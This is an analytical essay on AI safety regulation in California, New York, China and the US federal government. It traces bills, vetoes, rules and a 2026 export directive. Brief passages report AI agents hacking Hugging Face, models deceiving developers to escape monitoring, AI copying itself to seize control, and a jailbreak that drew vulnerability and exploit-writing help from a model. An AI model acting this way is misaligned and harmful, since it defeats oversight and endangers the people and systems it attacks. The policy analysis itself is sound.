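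The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. The Senate had approved an earlier version by 32 to 1 in May, so opposition had grown even as the bill became milder. Overriding a governor's veto in California takes two thirds of each house, which is 27 votes in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. The bill was six votes short of that in the Assembly, so its fate depended on the governor, Gavin Newsom.

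### The two coalitions

The bill was sponsored by the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (later called Encode) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy. Their allies included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women. More than 120 Hollywood celebrities signed a statement of support. These sponsors and supporters disagreed about much else, but they shared what Sabatier would call a policy core belief, that the state should make developers take precautions before anyone was hurt. "We have a history with technology of waiting for harms to happen," Wiener said, as quoted in Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

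The opponents included OpenAI, the California Chamber of Commerce, and the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun. Nine Democratic members of Congress from California also opposed the bill, including Nancy Pelosi, a former Speaker of the House. Their opposition must have made a veto easier for a Democratic governor, though it does not show that they persuaded him. The chamber's president said in a CalChamber (2024) statement that the bill would have stifled innovation and put California's position in the industry at "tremendous risk". Ng wanted narrower measures, such as rules against pornographic deepfakes.

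The two sides disagreed partly about two factual questions that evidence could in principle settle: whether the computing power used to train a model is a good guide to how dangerous it is, and whether strict rules would drive developers out of the state. For example, a threshold based on size would look much weaker if a small model trained on biological data turned out to be better at designing pathogens than the largest chatbots.

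Other disagreements were about values. Two people could agree that a model had a one-in-a-thousand chance of enabling a massacre and still disagree about whether its developer should withhold it, because they weighed the benefits differently or disagreed about who should bear the risk. The common complaint that the evidence was too thin involved both kinds of disagreement, since it combined a factual claim with an assumption that government should do nothing until the evidence improved.

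### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, sided with Wiener on that last question. He wrote on 29 September that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and he rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government. He objected to the bill's design. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, which he said could give the public a "false sense of security" if smaller ones proved just as dangerous. It also ignored how people used a model, so strict standards would apply even to a large model doing something trivial. He also thought the bill was not based on empirical analysis of how AI was developing.

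His first objection implies that the bill covered too little, and his second that it covered too much. Regulating uses would address the second, but California would then face the EU's difficulty with models that have no single purpose.

Newsom's objection about smaller models was stronger. A state agency would have revised the compute threshold every year from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would have remained, so the agency could not have extended the law to a dangerous model that cost less. An earlier draft, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)*, had also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as those above the threshold. That wording would have met part of Newsom's objection but made it harder for developers to know in advance whether the law applied.

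The bill's sponsors criticised the veto. Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) called the bill the country's "most promising opportunity" to put guardrails on AI development. *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), a joint release from Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, argued that the damage would extend beyond California because so many leading AI companies were based there.

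### The expert working group

On the day of the veto, Newsom also announced that he had recruited experts to advise the state (Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). Three people led the group: Li, who co-directs an AI institute at Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Supporters of SB 1047 had some reason to be suspicious, since Li had opposed it and politicians often commission a study to postpone a decision.

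The group published a draft for public comment in March 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), appeared on 17 June and based its advice on the principle "trust but verify". Industry Insider's *State Releases Frontier AI Policy Study Amid Looming Threat of Federal Limits* reports that it urged early action to limit potentially irreversible harm. Because one of the group's leaders had opposed the earlier bill, this advice probably carried more weight with sceptics than it would have coming from Hinton or Bengio.

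The group's main contribution was its treatment of evidence. Newsom had asked for rules based on evidence, but the companies held most of the evidence and did not have to share it, so the report recommended making them disclose more. A disclosure law could be passed before there was evidence for a stricter law, and could help produce that evidence. However, this approach works only if the dangers emerge gradually, because disclosure would come too late to help if the first clear evidence were a catastrophe. National Law Review's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework* (2025) lists the report's other main themes as the reporting of harmful incidents ("adverse events") and thresholds that change with the technology.

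### From the report to SB 53

Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in January 2025. At first it dealt mainly with whistleblowers and with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers, and the Senate passed it by 37 votes to none in May. After the report appeared, he added duties for developers. The final Senate vote on 13 September was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* records 59 votes in favour in the Assembly.

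The report did not endorse any bill, but the sponsors of SB 53 matched its recommendations to the bill's text in a letter printed in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025). The report recommended that companies explain how they manage risks, so the bill required them to publish a safety framework. It also recommended making the results of pre-release testing public, so the bill required a report with each new model. The bill copied the report's recommendation of compulsory incident reports from developers and voluntary ones from everyone else. The report also proposed stronger protection for whistleblowers.

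Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. In the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), the three leaders of the working group said that the act moved the state towards the principles in their report. The table compares the final text of SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

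| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | over 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train | over 10^26 operations |
| Companies covered | all developers of those models | all, but most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Harm in view | mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage | more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident |
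| Safety plan | written before training, to a standard of reasonable care | published and followed, with the content largely up to the developer |
| Shutdown | developer must be able to shut the model down | no duty |
| Release | barred if an unreasonable risk remains | allowed, with a published report |
| Outside audit | every year from 2026 | no duty, but the developer must describe its use of outside assessors |
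| Incident reports | within 72 hours, to the Attorney General | within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services; within 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblowers | employees, and contractors who work on critical risks | employees who work on critical risks |
| Large data centres | must identify customers able to train a covered model | no duty |
| New state body | nine-member Board of Frontier Models | no regulator |
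| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or an imminent threat | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 allows much smaller penalties than SB 1047 would have. For a model whose computation cost $200 million, SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of up to $20 million for a first violation that hurt someone and $60 million for a later one, as well as damages. SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation equals 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and a much smaller share for the largest developers.

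SB 53 also kept the feature of SB 1047 that Newsom had criticised most. It covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, regardless of how people use them, and applies its main duties to fewer companies. The legislature accepted his argument, stating in the act that smaller models might pose catastrophic risks in future and need another law. Newsom could reply that a poorly aimed threshold matters less when developers who cross it face only paperwork. Still, he evidently signed SB 53 because of changes to developers' duties rather than to which models the law covered.

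The chamber of commerce and the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, opposed SB 53 as well. The Chamber of Progress complained that terms such as "catastrophic risk" were vague and that the required documents would help competitors and criminals. It also objected to a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which the enacted law does not contain. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored both bills. The coalitions were therefore fairly stable, as Sabatier's framework predicts, and the compromise came from a governor and a group of experts who belonged fully to neither coalition.

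### What the legislature removed, and the first year

SB 53 became weaker in the Assembly in several ways. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) proposed annual outside audits from 2030, a date chosen to give the young auditing industry time to grow, but the enacted law requires none. The July text let the Attorney General update the definition of a large developer by regulation, whereas under the final law the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature. The July text also required companies to publish their assessments of the risks from models they use internally, but they now send summaries to the state in confidence. The final law is stronger in one respect, as its definition of catastrophic risk starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, down from 100 in the committee's version.

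The most important change may have been to the definition of an incident. The July text would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any loss of control that damaged property. The enacted law requires developers to report these events only if somebody dies or is injured. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

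SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and that July OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. The attack was a loss of control in the ordinary sense, but without an injury it would probably not count as one under SB 53. California might still have been entitled to a report if the agents had deceived OpenAI, but that would depend on details that the company is best placed to know. SB 1047 had a broader definition, which covered a model acting on its own, without a user's request, in a way that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. It allowed 72 hours to report. The sponsors had presented incident reporting as a way to gather evidence, but a law that requires reports mainly after a death or injury will produce little of it.

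Outsiders can judge only part of the law's first year. The frameworks and model reports are public, and the Attorney General can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, which gives legal force to promises that companies used to make voluntarily. Incident reports, summaries of internal risks and whistleblowers' complaints are exempt from the state's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised summary of incidents each year from January 2027, so official figures for 2026 were not due until after the first year.

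Enforcement also depends on staff. According to the Senate analysis, the state's Department of Justice asked for eight posts and about $2 million a year, and said it could not do the work without new funding. That estimate seems to date from when the department was going to receive the incident reports itself.

### New York and Illinois

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states. New York used it as one within three months. Its legislature had already passed a stricter bill in June 2025, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assemblymember Alex Bores and State Senator Andrew Gounardes. Like SB 1047, the act would have barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Technology companies lobbied against the bill while Governor Kathy Hochul took almost all the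 time the law allowed her to decide on it. She then proposed replacing nearly all of it with California's text.

The legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed on a version based on the California law. Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amendments removed the ban on release and adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold. They also cut the maximum penalties from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

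New York kept some stronger provisions. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days, and must describe their safety measures "in detail", whereas California requires them to describe only their "approach". A new office in the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, will supervise them. But New York adopted California's definition of an incident, so the shorter deadline applies to the same narrow set of events. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

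California's law probably made New York's weaker, because it gave a hesitant Governor Hochul a respectable alternative to the bill on her desk. Kingdon's point about ready-made solutions applies here too, since Hochul did not need to draft a milder law when Newsom had already signed one. But developers got similar rules in two large states, which removed one of their better arguments against state regulation, the cost of complying with many different laws. Meanwhile, federal politicians were trying to displace state laws altogether.

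Later measures returned to the outside checks that California had dropped. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. On 9 September 2026, two years after vetoing a bill with compulsory audits, Newsom signed two laws about auditors. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to designate and regulate independent verification organisations, which will evaluate the risks of AI systems, and to set the criteria for them by 1 January 2028. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and requires them to be independent of the companies they assess. Regulating auditors before requiring audits makes sense, because the legislators who postponed audits to 2030 had worried that there would not be enough competent auditors.

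### Why developers opposed one law and backed another

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 but supported the final RAISE Act. Anthropic also supported the RAISE Act, and its head of external affairs said that the New York and California laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". The favourable explanation is that the companies objected to particular provisions and supported the laws once those provisions were removed. SB 1047 could have blocked a model's release and exposed its developer to large damages under a standard that no court had yet applied to AI. The later laws mostly require what leading developers already did, and SB 53's sponsors called its requirements minimal compared with existing voluntary practice. A company that already pays for safety testing also has a legitimate interest in making its competitors do the same.

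Sceptics think that companies support mild laws in order to prevent strict ones. Events in New York fit this view, since industry lobbied against the bill and the two developers then praised a version with much smaller penalties and no ban on release. A network of political committees backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also announced plans to campaign against Bores. Brockman's politics are not necessarily OpenAI's, but a legislator considering sponsoring a similar bill would surely notice these plans.

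The older suspicion that large companies want regulation because it burdens their smaller rivals fits these laws less well. California exempts companies with revenue under $500 million from most of its law's duties, and New York's law applies only to companies above that figure.

Both of the main explanations predict that a developer will support a law that places little burden on it, so we cannot use its support for SB 53 or the RAISE Act to decide between them. Support for compulsory audits would be better evidence of good faith, because an auditor may find failings that the company would not have published. Continued support after a bad audit would be stronger evidence still, but under the Illinois timetable that could not happen before 2028.

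## China: how party and state bodies turn AI concerns into rules

Chinese agencies publish draft and final rules but do most of their bargaining in private, so outsiders have to infer from the texts who changed a rule and why. In California, committee analyses, recorded votes and a veto message show this fairly well for a bill. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, used the texts to trace how China's first three sets of AI rules were made in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). Those rules covered recommendation algorithms, "deep synthesis" (synthetic media) and generative AI.

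### The policy funnel

Sheehan describes a "policy funnel" with four layers. First, a change in the real world creates a problem. Second, Communist Party ideology and the priorities of the party's leader, Xi Jinping, determine how officials understand it. Third, scholars, journalists, think tanks and companies debate solutions. Fourth, party and state agencies bargain over the final text. Ideas often move back and forth between the layers. The funnel resembles Kingdon's three streams, except that the leadership's priorities largely take the place of elections.

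The 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms began with a 2017 party campaign against ByteDance's news apps, whose algorithms chose what people read and so weakened the party's control of public debate. While officials worked on a response, academics and journalists documented how scheduling algorithms endangered food delivery workers. The final rule protected those workers and required platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Companies can also influence the process. After face-swap videos alarmed the public and regulators, Tencent popularised "deep synthesis" as a milder term than "deepfakes", and the regulators adopted it (Carnegie Endowment, 2024).

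In 2023, Sheehan found little sign that Xi had managed the AI rules personally, though many foreign observers assume he decides everything important. State media did not credit him with directing the rules, and many provisions came from academics or think tanks. Xi did set the general direction, and nobody would have proposed something that contradicted his stated wishes. He may be more closely involved now that AI is a subject of his summits with the American president.

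| Body | Main role in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Party Central Committee | sets high-level policy and approves subjects for regulation |
| State Council (the cabinet) | issues national plans and prepares draft laws |
| National People's Congress | passes laws |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | controls online content, drafts most AI rules and coordinates other agencies |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | oversees industrial and commercial uses |
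| Ministry of Science and Technology | oversees research and ethics principles |
| Ministry of Public Security | handles policing and cybercrime |
| State Administration for Market Regulation | regulates competition and business conduct |
| TC260, a standards committee | writes technical standards for cybersecurity and AI |

The CAC has usually led the work on AI rules. It gets the Central Committee's approval for a subject, writes the draft with help from experts at other ministries' think tanks, and then persuades other agencies to sign the final version, which gives them a stake in enforcing it.

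Whether a Chinese AI document binds companies depends on its type. Laws do, as do the "measures" and "provisions" that agencies issue. Plans, principles, frameworks and "opinions" show what the leadership wants but usually carry no penalties of their own. Technical standards often supply the detail that a binding rule lacks. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*, give the example of the generative AI rule, which required developers to uphold "Core Socialist Values" without specifying how to test for them. TC260 published the tests several months later.

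Chinese agencies tend to write a narrow rule for each kind of AI and replace it when it proves inadequate, whereas the EU wrote one broad law. The CAC and its partners finished the deep synthesis rule five days before ChatGPT was released, and had published a draft rule on generative AI by the following April. Sheehan expected the narrow rules to lead to a comprehensive AI law, perhaps with a draft in 2023 or 2024. In January 2026, however, Jia and Long (2026), two lawyers at Han Kun, noted in their *Quick Review* of a new draft rule that China still had no dedicated AI law.

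### From concern to rule: AI companions

The draft they reviewed covered AI services that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. Chinese regulators already limited children's use of video games and phones because of addiction. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the case of a Florida teenager who killed himself after becoming attached to a character on the American service Character.AI. China had not had an equally well-known case, though Jia and Long mention press reports of extreme incidents that made regulation more urgent. In September 2025 TC260 added dependence on human-like AI to its list of risks.

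The CAC published the draft on 27 December 2025 and, in its consultation notice (2025), invited comments by email or post until 25 January. Five agencies issued the final measures on 10 April 2026. The CAC does not appear to have published the comments or a summary, so readers can see what changed between the two texts but not who asked for each change. The table draws on Singer and Sheehan for the draft, and on the translation and comparison in Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* (2026) for the final version.

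| Subject | Draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | any human-like AI that interacts emotionally with users | only "continuous" emotional interaction, with customer service, work, education and research tools excluded |
| Minors | guardian's permission for companionship services | no virtual partners or relatives for any minor; guardian's consent for other covered services under 14 |
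| User who mentions suicide | a person must take over the conversation | provider must help and contact a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | separate consent for all of them | separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| Older users | no imitation of their relatives | guidance and warnings |
| Penalties | mainly warnings and orders to correct | fines of up to 200,000 yuan, and orders to stop the service |

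Some of the changes match public criticism. The legal scholar Jeremy Daum had warned that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private could make a crisis worse. Singer and Sheehan had expected the CAC to soften the consent rule, because almost all developers train models on users' conversations. By contrast, the ban on virtual partners for minors is stricter than anything in the draft.

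The agencies did not settle what counts as "continuous emotional interaction". Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar and member of TC260, had proposed a test based on three criteria: whether the system is recognising emotions, whether the results affect its answers, and whether it writes in a structured, empathetic style. A conversation that met two of the three would fall under the rule. The test would have been more precise than the final wording, but harder for a company to apply to millions of conversations.

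Some of the duties that the measures place on providers cover users of every age. Providers must not encourage emotional dependence, and after two hours of continuous use they must remind people to watch the time. They must also submit a safety assessment to the provincial regulator when they launch a service, and again when it reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

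The largest fine is about $30,000, or 3 per cent of California's maximum for one violation of SB 53. Companies have more to fear from regulators, who can stop them from registering users or order them to close a service, and from app stores, which must check a service's safety assessment before listing it. ByteDance's Doubao had roughly 345 million monthly users in March 2026, so it had far more to lose from a suspension than from a fine.

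This probably explains why the big companies did more than the measures required. Tencent removed user-made companions from its Yuanbao app on 30 June. The Decoder's *China forces its biggest AI platforms to shut down humanlike chatbot personas* reports that Alibaba's Qwen removed its own in stages on 10 and 15 July. Doubao followed on the 15th, when the measures took effect. Adults could still legally have AI companions, but regulators had not yet published detailed standards. *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both companies blamed the resulting uncertainty. Users complained that identity checks would have protected children without closing the service to everyone else. One woman told Fortune (2026) that it felt as if parents had forced her and her companion apart.

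The effect on dependence is unclear. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to its companion app, Maoxiang, which may have better safeguards. But Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* reports that Maoxiang's privacy policy said only that it "may" verify ages, that children could register with an adult's details, and that smaller companion apps kept running. The required safety assessment has no separate category for emotional dependence, the harm that prompted the rule. In an article on the *Precise Regulation* of these services, the Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the measures define vulnerable people too narrowly and should take mental health into account. For example, a severely depressed adult may well need more protection than a healthy pensioner.

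Still, the process took 200 days from draft to force. Few legislatures could match that, partly because no Chinese legislature had to vote.

### What officials put first

In Sheehan's ranking, the rules aim first to control information and thereby maintain political stability, second to reduce AI's social and economic harms, and third to make China a world leader in AI. He considers leadership in AI regulation a small bonus that has not driven the rules. The companion measures fit this ranking fairly well, since their list of forbidden content starts with threats to national security and incitement to subvert the state, and includes suicide and self-harm only later.

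Officials' set phrase for balancing safety and growth is to give "equal weight" to development and security. It appears in the Fushun government's copy of an official Q&A on the 2023 generative AI measures, which also quotes Xi telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership body, to value the development of general AI and to guard against its risks. The phrase gives little guidance on what to give up when development and security conflict.

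The changes between drafts suggest that regulators are willing to compromise on requirements that would slow developers down, but not on political content or, in the case of the companion measures, on protecting children. The 2023 draft required training data and chatbots' answers to be "true and accurate", which no developer could guarantee, and the final version was much less restrictive. The final companion measures relaxed the consent rule that would have burdened developers most. They also encourage the use of companion apps for elderly people, after the State Council called in 2025 for faster development of such apps. Singer and Sheehan suggest that Chinese companies' rapid progress has made regulators somewhat bolder, which implies that regulators might become more lenient if those companies fell behind.

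### Extreme risk in official documents

Concern about losing control of AI entered Chinese policy mainly through statements of principle. Xi said in 2018 that China must make AI "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the phrase could refer to censorship, cyberattacks or a system that escapes human control. In 2021 an expert committee linked to the Ministry of Science and Technology wrote more plainly that people should keep control of AI and bear final responsibility for it. The Central Committee called for a system of AI safety supervision in July 2024. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and asked for early warning and emergency response.

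TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework of September 2024 was more specific. It described how AI systems could acquire resources, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. The revised edition of September 2025 gave more attention to loss of control and to models that could help people make weapons. The framework gives developers advice but creates no legal duties.

The government also included AI in the national emergency plan it revised in early 2025. Officials are therefore supposed to prepare for AI emergencies, whereas Britain's public risk register still treats AI only as a chronic risk. But a mention in a general plan is much less specific than a detailed scenario with somebody in charge. In October 2025 the legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. The article took effect in January 2026 and commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure,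 and to strengthening ethical standards, risk monitoring and safety supervision. It is binding, but it mostly describes what the state will do and sets no test that a developer must pass before releasing a model.

The 2025 framework covered both emotional dependence and loss of control. Within ten months, emotional dependence had its own binding rule, but loss of control did not get a comparable one. The closest measures were more general or less binding. New ethics rules in spring 2026 required reviews of AI work that might pose ethical risks, with expert review for some projects affecting people's behaviour, emotions or health. In May, the CAC and two other agencies issued guidance on AI agents, called "opinions" (Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026)).

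Foreign readers can easily confuse that guidance with the companion rule. In *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots*, Maynard explains that Chinese companies use the same word for a chatbot with a personality and for an agent that carries out tasks. Reports that these companies were removing their "agents" in July referred only to the chatbots.

This record supports different readings of how seriously China takes extreme risk. The favourable reading is that the concern has moved from expert committees to the Politburo, emergency planners and the legislature in a few years, much as earlier concerns did before they became rules. The sceptical reading is that officials talk broadly about safety but focus enforcement on content and consumer protection. A third possibility is that the documents are meant largely to impress foreigners. Sheehan found that global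 leadership was not an important motive, which counts against this, but he was studying binding rules, and a non-binding framework is a much easier way to make an impression.

The sceptics seem right about what developers must do today, though the favourable reading of where policy is heading may still be correct. China already makes companies register algorithms and assess the safety of some services before launch, so the CAC could add tests for dangerous capabilities more easily than a government that had to create such procedures from scratch. If the CAC required these tests and blocked a major Chinese model that failed them, that would support the favourable reading much more strongly than further speeches would.

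Chinese experts who work on extreme risk do not necessarily put it first either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a November report from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, treats misuse and crime, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns. It calls for "forward-looking assessment" of catastrophic risks because nobody understands well enough what could trigger them. For harms that would be widespread and hard to reverse, however, it recommends testing before release, limits set in advance and a way to shut the system down. The report's co-leads are from Renmin University of China and the University of Cambridge, and its contributors include people from companies such as Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. It states that it does not represent any country's position.

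### The channel with the United States

American politicians often cite competition with China as a reason to avoid strict AI rules, but the two governments have begun to discuss AI risks. Their negotiators talked about AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

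ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which are almost identical apart from the terminology. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and China's State Council called them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Donald Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the talks are specifically about systems far more capable than people. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that Trump and Xi agreed on the term, but the Chinese announcement did not use it.

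Both governments said the dialogue would cover benefits as well as risks. In a speech in New York on 10 November, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). The channel would let either side promptly warn the other about a serious incident. The September announcements did not define an incident or commit either government to report one, so the channel's value will depend on whether officials are willing to admit embarrassing failures to a rival.

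The White House said the next exchange would take place by November, while the State Council said it would take place in November. Bessent expected a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, around the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November, to advance the dialogue, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026). It is unconfirmed whether the promised exchange on AI took place there.

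## The White House, 2026: from voluntary testing to an export order and an accord

Donald Trump's administration, which later agreed to discuss AI risks with China, began its term by abolishing the federal government's main measures against them. Joe Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023, summarised in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023), told agencies to make AI systems safe, protect privacy, reduce discrimination and deal with disruption to jobs. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to make developers of the largest models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. His AI Action Plan, released that July, aimed to win an "AI race" through faster innovation and more infrastructure, as Arnold & Porter's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) explains.

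Some federal testing was voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had submitted models to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. CAISI is the American counterpart of Britain's AI Security Institute.

### The order on early access

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the public because of what it could do to computer networks. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, a newsletter article (binarybreakaway, 2026), traces the president's later order to that announcement. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) warns that such models can find unknown flaws in software, write code to exploit them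 and carry out complex operations with little human help. A bank or hospital could use the same abilities to find its own flaws before attackers do, so it mattered a great deal who got access and when.

A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* (2026) describes months of reported debate over how to weigh officials' fears for national security against the administration's reluctance to regulate. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had an order ready in late May and had invited the heads of the leading companies to the signing. It called off the ceremony hours before it was due to begin. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology vendor, attributes the delay to Trump's concern about American competitiveness. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June, "quietly", according to The Washington Times (2026).

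BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds two notable differences between the draft and the signed order. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before the developer shared it with other trusted partners, while the signed order allows up to 30. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days. The signed order also adds the commerce secretary to the officials whom the agencies must consult.

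The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask whether its model qualified, lend it to the government and work with officials to choose the partners who would get it early. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, and the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

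Trump issued the order under his authority to direct federal agencies, and it placed no duty on companies. It expressly ruled out reading its section on frontier models as authority for compulsory licensing. The NSA's test covered only cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but ordinary at hacking would not have qualified.

The order brought the intelligence agencies into the testing of frontier models before release and gave that testing the president's backing. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order the administration's first direct engagement with such testing, which is a slight overstatement given CAISI's earlier work.

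### The export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, more than seven weeks before the framework was due. The two share one underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute both helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

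Officials then learned that researchers at Amazon had reported a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a government directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government cited national security but gave no details in its letter. Anthropic said officials had provided only verbal evidence of the jailbreak.

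Export controls usually restrict the sale of sensitive goods abroad, but they can also treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export. This is why the directive covered Anthropic's staff. The company did not name the statute, but it was probably the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a single company to get a licence by writing to it, without first publishing a rule. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) described the directive as an escalation in the use of export controls on frontier models.

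Anthropic complied but disputed the reasoning. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. Closing Fable 5 to foreigners would achieve little if they could get the same help from a Chinese model.

These results come from the company whose product was at stake. They show that what Amazon's researchers extracted was unremarkable, but they do not rule out that a more determined user of the same trick might have found something worse. Anthropic answered that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though it expected that somebody eventually would. The government may have known things it could not disclose, but it had published no evidence, so outsiders could check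 only one side's account.

On 26 June the government allowed Mythos 5 to return to a set of American organisations. Officials could vet each recipient, which helps explain why the version with fewer safeguards came back before the public one. *Fable's Return and Fallout* quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, as citing "significant progress" in the negotiations.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. He said in a letter, quoted in The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to work with the government on standards and releases for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, presents these promises as the condition for dropping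 the licence requirement. Anthropic separately offered the government earlier access to its most advanced models, computing power for research, and staff to work alongside official testers.

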